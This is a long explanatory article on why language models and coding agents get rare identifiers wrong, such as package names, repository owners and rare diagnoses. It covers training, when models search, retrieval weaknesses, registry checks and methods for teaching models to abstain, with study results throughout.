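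Liu and colleagues seem to have trained the models on the same PopQA facts they tested, repeating the questions three times. These gains therefore show how well a model can memorize a chosen list, but not whether it recalls other rare facts better. Even on that list, the 14-billion-parameter model got more than a third of the questions wrong.

The method also made Qwen3-4B worse at some tasks. Its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 66.1% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.6% to 81.0% on school mathematics problems. Accuracy barely changed on a broad knowledge test and rose on harder mathematics. Standard fine-tuning on the facts did far more damage, cutting the score on the school problems to 0.5%.

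None of these training experiments measured recall of package names or repository addresses. A developer could use the same methods on a package registry, and teaching a model a name should take less text than teaching it a whole article. But PyPI and npm hold millions of names, and Lin and colleagues found that recall became harder as the collection grew.

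## Looking things up: search, retrieval and registry checks

Extra training on rare entities is expensive, and it can't cover a project created last month. An agent doesn't need to have memorized the name of librepods' owner, because it can look it up on the project's GitHub page.

Looking something up takes four steps. The agent has to decide to look, find a source about the right thing, answer from that source, and confirm that the identifier belongs to what the user meant. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 81% of the time.

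### Deciding to look

*When Not to Trust Language Models*, which introduced PopQA in 2022, also tested how much retrieval helps. The researchers placed the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph before each question. With that help, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions, of which GPT-3 answered 19% correctly from memory. For GPT-3 itself, the paragraph helped on some questions and did harm on others:

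| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the paragraph | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without the paragraph | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34% to 41%. Accuracy would have reached 51% if GPT-3 had used the retrieved paragraph only when it helped. Most of the harm came from paragraphs that lacked the answer, and it mainly affected questions about popular subjects, which GPT-3 could often answer without retrieval.

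The researchers therefore retrieved a paragraph only when the subject's Wikipedia page views fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. The best version also had GPT-3 write its own background passages. It scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike.

Most software packages have no Wikipedia page, so an agent can't use this threshold for them. Many later methods look for signs of uncertainty in the model instead, and *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 35 of them. These methods depend on the model being less certain when it is wrong, but its confidence often doesn't fall enough for rare entities.

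Chat products now usually let the model decide when to search, and how often models search varies widely. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 requests from real users to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%.

The instructions that companies give their models explain some of this variation. When the researchers gave o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, the number of requests on which it ran a search fell from 634 to 478. When they gave o4-mini's instructions to GPT-5.3-chat, its number rose only from 140 to 169, so the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

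Searching more often did not guarantee better answers. For requests where a model had chosen to search, Amani and colleagues had another language model rate the answers with search on and off. Search raised the factual accuracy rating by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale for three of the models. For Claude, which searched most, the rating fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29. Answers to requests where the models had chosen not to search scored higher, at 3.85 to 4.42. The models may be good at recognizing what they can answer from memory, or those requests may have been easier.

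A more direct test needs questions that a model can't answer from memory. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 questions from news stories published on November 17 and 18, 2025, which was, to the authors' knowledge, after the models' training data ended. They added 200 common-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. It did not search on the other 152, and on 90 of these it chose "not enough information", although its search tool would probably have found the answer.

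The models searched partly because of how the questions were worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with one of the 200 common-knowledge questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model as the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it did not know the answer and failed to act on that. The two models that searched most selectively scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a year or such a word, and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest.

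This matters for agents because "clone librepods" contains no hint that the project is new. The news questions were also about recent facts, so the results don't show how often models search for something old and obscure. The researchers told most of the models to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know, but GPT-5 mini didn't receive this instruction because of a coding error.

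Mistral Small's behavior suggests that a model can detect a gap in its knowledge without acting on it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) supports this, finding that a simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activity whether a task needed a tool, even for models that failed completely when told to reason about the choice first. Beginning the model's response with a sentence based on that prediction, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", reduced unnecessary tool calls and preserved accuracy on hard tasks. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) cites other work that found a similar gap between judging a tool necessary and calling it, and found that the gap narrows when the agent states its judgment explicitly.

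### Cloning a project with and without search

Spira and colleagues measured how much the decision to search matters for one kind of identifier. They first gave six models without tools only the name of a project and asked for a command to clone it. Ten projects were from 2025 and trending on GitHub, and five were famous ones from 2013 to 2018. Each model answered 100 times per project, for 9,000 answers.

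The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and 0.9% of answers about the old ones. The rate for recent projects ranged from 72.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for both Gemini 2.5 models. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

This comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from rarity. The old projects each had more than 180,000 stars and had been online for years, so people had written about them far more. Many of the recent ones were probably missing from the training data. Age, fame and absence from the data therefore changed together. Adding old projects with few stars would help separate their effects.

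Spira and colleagues attribute the difference to absence from the training data, because every recent project that a model got right was older than that model's official training cutoff. A few results suggest that rarity also played a part. GPT-5.2 named the right owner of UI-TARS-desktop, a project from January 2025, in 98% of its answers, but it never named the right owner of Archon, which appeared less than three weeks later. Claude Opus 4.5 always got Archon right. GPT-5.2's training data may have included Archon too rarely for the model to learn the owner. Alternatively, UI-TARS-desktop may have been easier to guess, since its owner is ByteDance, the company behind the UI-TARS models.

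The researchers then tested coding assistants that could search the web. In one of them, Cursor CLI, they used three models, five projects and nine ways of phrasing the request. They recorded whether the model searched before cloning:

| | Right repository | Wrong or nonexistent repository | Share of runs that gave an address |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a search | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) | 68% |
| Without a search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) | 32% |

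Runs without a search accounted for 438 of the 500 errors, or 88%. The models chose when to search, so the runs in the two rows may differ in other ways. But the wording of the request changed both the search rate and the error rate for the same model and project, which makes it likely that searching caused most of the improvement. For librepods, with 20 runs per phrasing, the results for two of the models were:

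| Request | Gemini 3 Flash searched | Gemini 3 Flash was wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clone librepods" | 95% | 6% | 0% | 100% |
| "I need to clone librepods" | 80% | 26% | 45% | 65% |
| "print a shell command to clone librepods" | 10% | 90% | 80% | 20% |

No phrasing worked well for every model, and the same change in wording had opposite effects on Gemini and Claude Sonnet. A user who found that "clone" worked with Gemini would get the wrong repository every time with Claude Sonnet.

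The assistant also matters. In Cursor CLI, four models from the Gemini and GPT families searched in 59% to 99% of runs on recent projects and were wrong in 1.5% to 8%. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and made no errors. Another assistant, Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in only about 15% of runs. About 53 of the 60 addresses it gave after searching were right, and all of the roughly 227 it gave without searching were wrong. In 43% of runs it gave no usable address, which did no harm.

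### Finding the right source

An agent that looks something up still depends on the search system, or retriever, to find the right page. Retrievers work in two main ways. Word-matching systems, of which BM25 is the best known, score a page by the words it shares with the query and give more weight to rare words. Dense retrievers use a neural network to turn the query and each page into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and return the pages whose vectors are most similar to the query's.

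Rarity can be an advantage in word matching, because rarer words get more weight. In a simplified version of the formula, a word's weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of passages divided by the number that contain the word. In a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, a name that appears in ten of them has a weight of about 14.6, while a word that appears in a tenth of them has a weight of 2.3. An unusual name such as "librepods" therefore affects the search results far more than a common word in the same query.

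Dense retrievers are better than keyword search at finding passages that express the same idea in different words, but their neural networks have to learn to represent names. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong et al., 2021) tested this with questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" A search counted as successful if any of the top 20 passages contained the answer. DPR, a leading dense retriever at the time, succeeded on 49.7% of the questions, while the keyword method BM25 succeeded on 72.0%. On Natural Questions, which DPR had trained on, DPR did better, with 80.1% to BM25's 64.4%.

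DPR did well on the most common entities, but its accuracy dropped quickly as they became rarer, while BM25's changed much less. Training DPR further on birthplace questions about other people raised its success on such questions from 25.4% to 73.9%. Almost all of that gain came from changing how it represented passages. Changing only how it represented questions raised success to just 45.4%. Rare entities thus seemed hard for DPR partly because it stored the passages about them too close together to tell apart.

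Newer retrievers still have this weakness, at least on PopQA. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, divided its questions by how often their subjects appear, and measured how often the top ten passages contained the answer:

| Retriever | Rare subjects (10–100) | Medium (100–10,000) | Common (over 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
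| BGE | 53.9% | 57.4% | 82.4% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| Gemma | 53.8% | 66.9% | 88.7% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

Every dense retriever in the table except RPDR beat BM25 by more than 25 points on common subjects but trailed it by at least seven on rare ones. NV-Embed and Gemma did much better than Contriever on common subjects but only slightly better on rare ones. The results for rare subjects were closer on the questions from Sciavolino and colleagues, where BM25 found answers 48.3% of the time, NV-Embed 48.4% and Gemma 49.3%.

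RPDR is a version of Contriever that Zhang and colleagues trained on extra questions about rare entities. They kept only questions that a second model could reconstruct from their vectors, because they expected these to be easier to learn. Training on a random selection of the extra questions raised success on rare subjects from 52.3% to 66.8%, so most of the gain came from the extra training rather than from how the questions were chosen. But the extra questions used templates similar to PopQA's, and DPR also improved greatly after training on questions with the same pattern as the test questions. The gain may therefore be smaller on questions that users phrase in their own way.

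Some entities are hard to find for reasons other than frequency. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for "blind spots", relevant entities that dense retrievers consistently miss.

The researchers mixed a target's Wikipedia paragraph with 799 unrelated ones, then searched using the paragraph of a related entity. For example, a search with the paragraph on Romanesque architecture should find a church built in that style. The retrieval model Contriever ranked the target in the top 50 about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

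This is harder than searching for an entity by name, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean the entity is rare. But the failures were systematic enough that Taghavi and colleagues could predict an entity's score from its vector alone, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 across eight retrievers. They used these predictions to find entities likely to score low and added background text about them to the search index. This improved a standard measure of ranking quality by an average of 4.5 points out of 100.

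A dense retriever can also favor an answer that it already knows. It usually starts as a language model, so it has stored facts of its own. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, compared pairs of passages that were identical except for the answer. One contained the familiar answer and the other an alternative of the same type. They measured the retriever's prior preference as

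x = log p(familiar answer) − log p(alternative)

where p is the probability that the underlying language model gives each answer before it sees either passage. A retriever that judged only whether a passage addressed the question would score both passages about equally, whatever the value of x. In all eight retrievers tested, a larger x went with a larger advantage for the familiar answer. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for DPR to 0.52 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding, a much newer system.

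The bias persisted, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.30, when the passage with the familiar answer was about a different relation and so didn't address the question. The experiment used short, artificial sentences and one-token answers, and included only cases in which the model already preferred the familiar answer, so it can't be used to estimate how often the bias changes the results of a real search. But it shows how training frequency can affect an answer even after an agent decides to look it up. If a retriever's underlying model links librepods to the owner of a better-known project, pages that mention that owner may rank higher.

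Shared names cause a similar problem. *Automatic Creation of Named Entity Recognition Datasets by Querying Phrase Representations* (2022) describes an earlier finding that retrievers returned pages about Apple the company for questions about the British rock band Apple. Agents may worsen the problem when they choose among the results, since Amani and colleagues found that agents strongly prefer to cite popular web addresses.

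### Using what the search returns

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a search of programming documentation only sometimes returns the right source. For *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, they wrote 622 Python tasks, each requiring one particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 93.7% of the functions that appeared more than 100 times, but only 38.6% of those that appeared ten times or fewer.

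To help, the researchers had the model draft a call, used the draft to search the documentation, and let the model try again with the result in its prompt. They deliberately set the retriever to return the right page only half of the time. GPT-4o's results were:

| | Rare functions | Medium | Common functions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 38.6% | 78.7% | 93.7% | 66.4% |
| Documentation every time | 47.9% | 53.3% | 54.6% | 51.5% |
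| Documentation only when needed | 55.4% | 82.0% | 94.2% | 74.6% |

Always adding documentation improved results on rare functions but worsened them on common ones so much that GPT-4o performed better overall without it. The model often followed the wrong page even when it could have written the correct call without documentation.

In the last row, the system fetched documentation only if the drafted function was missing from an index of real functions or the model gave any part of the function's name a probability below 0.8. It fetched documentation for 51% of the tasks with rare functions and 3% of those with common ones. Confidence was therefore a useful trigger here, although these models are now old.

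In tests with StarCoder2-3B, a small coding model, retrieved documentation reduced accuracy on common functions unless the retriever found the right page more than about 80% of the time. When the retriever always found the right page, a short summary of the function's name and arguments raised overall accuracy from 41.8% to 86.8%. The name alone raised it only to 52.7%, because the model also needed the list of arguments.

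More recent systems still make such errors. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case in which the model had the right identifier, but the system used a different one returned by a search. In other cases, searches for obscure historical facts found nothing and the system gave an empty answer, although the model might have answered correctly without tools. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* cites evidence that agents repeat a tool's wrong output in their answers even when they note the conflict in their written reasoning.

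Neither search nor memory is always the better source for an agent. But for rare identifiers, memory is so unreliable that even a mediocre search usually improves accuracy. Documentation that was right only half the time raised StarCoder2-3B's accuracy on rare functions from 11.6% to 46.1%.

### Defenses against invented packages

Package names are easier to look up than most facts because public registries list them all. In August 2026, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared seven ways to stop models from inventing package names. The researchers tested eight open models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. For each language, the models recommended packages for 1,000 tasks based on descriptions of popular packages.

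Only one of the seven methods consults a registry. The others change how the model selects words or prompt it to check its own output. The table gives the average share of invented names, weighting every model and language equally. Because a method can also reduce inventions by suggesting fewer packages, the last column shows the number of real names in all the models' Python answers.

| Method | How it works | Invented names | Real names, Python |
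|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability | 29.7% | 60,200 |
| Registry retrieval | Adds information on five packages from the registry to the prompt | 18.1% | 53,000 |
| Greedy decoding | Always picks the most probable token | 25.6% | 38,600 |
| Self-Refine | Has the model criticize and revise its answer up to five times | 25.6% | 32,000 |
| Nudging | Takes words from a second model when the first is unsure | 26.5% | 13,900 |
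| Contrastive decoding | Favors tokens that a stronger model rates higher than a weaker one does | 29.8% | 18,000 |
| DoLa | Favors tokens that gain probability between the model's early and late layers | 38.0% | 34,900 |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Applies DoLa only where the model is uncertain | 33.8% | 35,700 |

Registry retrieval removed the most inventions and kept 88% as many real names as the default, while nudging kept only 23% as many. The reduction for greedy decoding is less certain than it looks, because two of the eight models have reported rates identical to their default rates in all four languages, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

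A real package can still be useless for the task, so the researchers also measured what they call package utility. They compared each answer with a set of relevant packages and combined precision (the share of suggestions that were relevant) with recall (the share of relevant packages that the model suggested):

utility = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose two packages are relevant, and a model suggests four packages, including one of those two. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and utility is 0.33. An empty answer contains no invented packages but has a utility of zero.

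Greedy decoding had the highest utility under all five definitions of a relevant package, followed by Self-Refine, so many of the real names that greedy decoding dropped were probably irrelevant. The ranking seems to leave out registry retrieval, which prevented the most invented names, so it is unclear whether retrieval also gave the most useful suggestions.

Registry retrieval cut the average rate of invented names from 22% to 11% in Python, from 35% to 12% in Ruby and from 38% to 13% in Rust. In JavaScript it raised the rate from 23% to 36%, and seven of the eight models got worse. The researchers suspect a problem with the JavaScript index or the retrieval settings but did not identify the cause. These small models still invented names even when the prompt contained real ones.

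The benefit could be larger when the request contained a false name. When asked to use Python packages that didn't exist, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gave invented names 77% of the time by default and 11% with registry retrieval. In Ruby, however, retrieval reduced its rate only from 90% to 83%. Either registry retrieval or Self-Refine had the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Methods that only change how the model picks tokens did badly, probably because seeing the false name in the prompt made the model more likely to repeat it, and those methods didn't check whether the name was real.

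### Why a real name can still be the wrong one

An agent could also look up each name in the registry after choosing it and reject any that don't exist. This check would stop almost all invented names from reaching an install command. But it would accept tabula, the plain-text formatter that an agent might install instead of tabula-py.

The value of such a check depends on how many wrong answers happen to exist. Among the answers that pass,

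share correct = correct / (correct + real but wrong)

In the study of SNOMED medical codes, most of GPT-5.2's wrong codes were real ones, so checking whether a code exists would catch only one in five of its errors. Rejecting the nonexistent codes would raise the share of codes that are correct from 30% to 35% for GPT-5.2 and from 45% to 52% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Jain and colleagues found the same limitation with cloud functions. StarCoder2-3B's accuracy on rare functions was 36.0% when it received documentation only if the function in its draft didn't exist, and 46.1% when it always received documentation. Some drafts named a real function that was wrong for the task, or used the right function incorrectly, so the check didn't trigger a search for them.

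Repository addresses have this problem too. In 34% to 64% of the wrong addresses for recent projects, depending on the model, the owner was a real GitHub account with no connection to the project. All of these would pass a check that the account exists. Checking the full address would catch many, but GitHub users often copy a project to their own accounts under the same name, and such a copy would pass even if it were years out of date.

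To confirm an identifier, an agent has to compare what it points to with what the user asked for. An agent that read the registry's description of tabula would see that the package has nothing to do with PDFs. For a DOI, the agent can open the record and compare the title and authors with those of the intended paper. A project's own documentation is better evidence than a similar name, since it usually gives the exact install command.

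Sometimes the request doesn't contain enough information for this comparison. Several projects share the name antigravity-manager, and Gemini 3 Flash cloned the wrong one in 55% of runs even though it searched every time. More searching would not have helped much, because the name alone didn't identify the project the user wanted, but the model could have asked the user which one they meant.

### When lookup removes the effect of training frequency

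If an agent searches in a share s of cases, its overall accuracy is

accuracy = s × accuracy with search + (1 − s) × accuracy from memory

In the Cursor CLI tests, the agent's overall accuracy is 0.68 × 93.4% + 0.32 × 0.9%, or about 64%. Models named the owners of the famous old projects correctly from memory 99.1% of the time, so if the agent searched equally often and equally well for those projects, its accuracy would be about 95%. The 31-point difference would come entirely from the 32% of cases in which it didn't search.

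Searching every time would close this gap, as long as the search worked equally well for both groups. A developer can enforce this by letting an agent install or clone something only if its identifier appeared in a search result or registry record during the same task. Then neither the agent's confidence nor the user's phrasing matters. For famous projects, the rule adds a delay and, if the search is poor, may add some errors.

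When the model decides whether to search, training frequency can still affect the result. The model may search for a name it has never seen but answer from memory when a name seems familiar, even if it never learned who owns the project. That would leave the most errors on moderately rare projects, which Spira and colleagues did not test.

Mandatory lookup also works better when the user gives an exact package name than when they give only a loose description. Given an exact name, a registry returns the package's record however few downloads it has. Given a description, the agent has to choose from a ranked list, and a ranking that favors popular projects can put the obscure one the user wanted too far down for the agent to see.

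## Training models to abstain

Some searches fail, and some agents have no search tool. If an agent can't find out who owns librepods, it should stop or ask the user. Models often guess instead, partly because most tests of language models reward guessing.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, however unsure the model is, because some answer always has a chance of being correct.

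"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each response, and the grading instructions may still lead it to score "I don't know" below a fair response with invented details. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they can end up choosing one that guesses more.

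Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, first as plain questions and then with an instruction to always make a best guess:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

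On the plain questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy because it stopped abstaining.

GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly. The instruction made it answer nearly all the questions it had previously skipped, about 62% of the whole set. If its other answers stayed the same, it got only about 9% of these right, compared with 43%, still less than half, of the questions it had chosen to answer.

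### A stated penalty for wrong answers

To make abstaining worthwhile, Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

If abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when its expected score, (p − t)/(1 − t), is positive, which means its confidence p must exceed the threshold t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An agent that is 5% sure of an identifier would score (0.05 − 0.9)/0.1 = −8.5 on average by guessing, so it should abstain.

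Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is small and abstain when it is large. If the penalty is hidden, a model that suits one penalty will guess too rarely or too often for another.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from 2025. They offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty. They also tested a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1:

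| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Scoring stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Every model did better when the questions stated how answers would be scored, and adding the check helped further. But when the questions didn't mention scoring, the check lowered every model's accuracy, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

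Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, so they would have done better by never answering. The answers they gave were right less often than the stated thresholds of 75% and 90%, respectively.

Instructions and checks may do even less for smaller models. Huang and colleagues tried five methods that need no further training, including cautious prompts, self-correction and comparing several samples. The methods removed at most about 8% of near-certain errors while keeping at least 97% of correct answers.

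### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers can encourage guessing. If the model hasn't stored the answer to a training question, the example teaches it to give a specific answer anyway. According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and others (2024) found that training on new facts at first reduced false answers but later increased them. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Kang and others showing that fine-tuning can reinforce false answers when the model is uncertain.

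R-Tuning, a method from 2023, trains the model to decline questions it can't answer. Wei and colleagues tested a version in which they sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting data. A question that the model got right only once in 256 attempts kept its correct answer, so training still taught the model to answer questions it was very likely to get wrong.

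They compared this with other kinds of training on four sets of questions. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B, answering from memory, were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
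| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

R-Tuning made Llama abstain on nearly half the questions, but the answers it still gave were no more accurate than before, because it withheld about the same share of its right answers as of its wrong ones. R-Tuning worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, raising accuracy on answered questions from 27% to 46%, but the model abstained on 79% of questions.

### Rewarding abstention

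In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Its training algorithm samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention. If a group of G answers contains R right ones and W wrong ones, and the rest are abstentions, the average reward is (R − W)/G. An abstention's reward is therefore above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. This encourages the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right. With a right-or-wrong reward, an abstention gets the same −1 as a wrong answer, and in the experiment abstentions soon almost disappeared.

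Abstention training with TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% and lowered its accuracy by about one point. Its accuracy was nearly six points lower than with reinforcement learning that scored answers only as right or wrong. When the models also received retrieved documents, Llama trained with TruthRL got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong, so lookup and abstention training worked well together.

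The method is less reliable on hard questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the Llama model trained with TruthRL answered 8.2% of questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly from memory. A model that had fully learned the reward would have abstained on most of the questions it got wrong. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers also favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, whereas an agent that needs 95% accuracy would need a penalty of 19. Reinforcement learning can strengthen abstention only if the model sometimes abstains during training, but the model may name the same wrong owner in every sample.

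RLCR, another method from 2025, rewards accurate confidence. The model states a confidence q with each answer, and the reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared difference between that result and q. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, and is then p². A guess at an owner's name that has a 5% chance of being right still earns 0.0025 on average. The method therefore teaches a model to report low confidence in a guess but not to withhold it, so the agent's developer has to set the confidence threshold below which the agent stops.

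### The limit on coverage

No method of abstaining can increase the number of questions a model answers correctly. *One Score, Two Decisions* uses this limit to calculate how many questions a model can answer at a required accuracy.

Suppose a model would get a share p of N questions right, and it answers only a share c of them. The cN questions it answers can include at most pN correct answers. Their accuracy therefore can't exceed p/c (or 1, if that is smaller). For an accuracy of at least τ,

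c ≤ p/τ

If a model gets 2% of questions about obscure packages right when it answers all of them, and 95% of the answers it gives must be correct, it can answer at most 0.02/0.95, or 2.1%, of the questions. For 1,000 questions, that is at most 21 answers, 20 of them correct. For the recent GitHub projects, where models without tools named the right owner at most 7.6% of the time, the limit is 8%.

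The model can reach the limit only if its confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Suppose instead that its confidence has an AUROC of 0.9, which is very good, and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. With 2% knowledge and a 95% accuracy requirement, coverage falls from 2.1% to about 0.01%, or one question in 10,000. When the model knows so few answers, even a small share of its wrong answers can outnumber the correct ones at high confidence.

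The limit applies to a fixed set of answers. Search and retrieval can raise it because they change the answers themselves.

### A test on rare diseases

In August 2026, the researchers behind *One Score, Two Decisions* tested the limit on medical diagnosis. They used 2,000 patient records, each listing findings such as seizures or short stature and giving the confirmed diagnosis. Of these patients, 939 had ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than ten people per million. Each language model suggested up to five diseases with its confidence in each. The results for the first suggestion were:

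| System | Right, less rare diseases | Right, ultra-rare diseases | Highest possible accuracy on a tenth of ultra-rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% | 7–46% |
| Five medical models | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% | 36–76% |
| DeepSeek-V4, three versions | 41–50% | 15.8–22.4% | 100% |
| Retriever | 31.4% | 25.6% | 100% |

None of the small open models could have reached 50% accuracy by answering only a tenth of the ultra-rare cases, however well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. If it is enough for a doctor to find the right disease among the five suggestions, this limit rules out only four of the eight models.

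A few well-known diseases exaggerate the drop in performance from less rare to ultra-rare diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for 35% of the less rare cases. When each disease was weighted equally, the small models did two to six times worse on ultra-rare diseases, instead of roughly nine to 25 times worse. A disease's prevalence is also only a rough guide to how often it appears in training text, which the researchers could not measure.

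For one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, token probability was misleading on ultra-rare diseases. Its AUROC was 0.79 for less rare diseases but 0.36 for ultra-rare ones, where wrong diagnoses tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. Abstaining when the probability was low would therefore have tended to discard right answers and keep wrong ones. The model's stated confidence ranked its answers much better, but that couldn't make it safe because only 4.3% of its diagnoses were correct.

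The retriever was far more useful. It compares the patient's findings with profiles of 8,553 diseases, without using a language model, and gives more weight to findings that few diseases share. Its confidence is measured by the gap between the scores of its first and second choices. On the tenth of ultra-rare cases with the largest gap, its first choice was right 74–83% of the time, depending on which cases the researchers compared. The small models were right on 2–18% of the cases selected by their own confidence. Some could not single out a tenth of the cases this way. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave its highest confidence to 92% of them.

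Selecting by the top score instead of the gap between the top two scores reduced the retriever's accuracy from 81.0% to 45.8%. A patient with many recorded findings gets high scores for many diseases. If each score is the sum of a part shared by all diseases and a part specific to one disease, subtracting the second-highest score from the highest cancels the shared part.

But that shared part can help detect when the correct answer is missing from the list. In a separate test of document search, the researchers hid some of the relevant documents, and the gap was the worst of three signals for telling whether any relevant ones remained. An agent choosing from a registry's search results faces the same problem if the package the user wants isn't among them.

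The retriever's 74–83% is uncertain because many disease profiles draw on the same published case reports as the patient records. The researchers had already removed any finding from a profile if its only source was the patient's own publication. A stricter control removed every finding which that publication supported, even if other publications supported it too. Accuracy on all ultra-rare cases then fell from 25.6% to 5.2%, and accuracy on the most confident tenth fell to 12.3%.

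The stricter control probably removes too much genuine information. On 243 ultra-rare cases from three independent collections, the unchanged retriever was right 23.0% of the time, though individual collections ranged from 0% to 53.8%. Across the range of controls, selecting by the gap raised accuracy to between 2.4 and 3.3 times the retriever's average. That improvement is firmer evidence for the method than the 74–83% figure.

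The advantage over language models also largely disappeared with DeepSeek-V4. It was right about 69–79% of the time on the tenth of cases where it was most confident, under a looser definition of a correct diagnosis and with ties broken in its favor. Abstention therefore seems to become useful once a model gets about a fifth of rare cases right, even if it still has to leave most of them unanswered.

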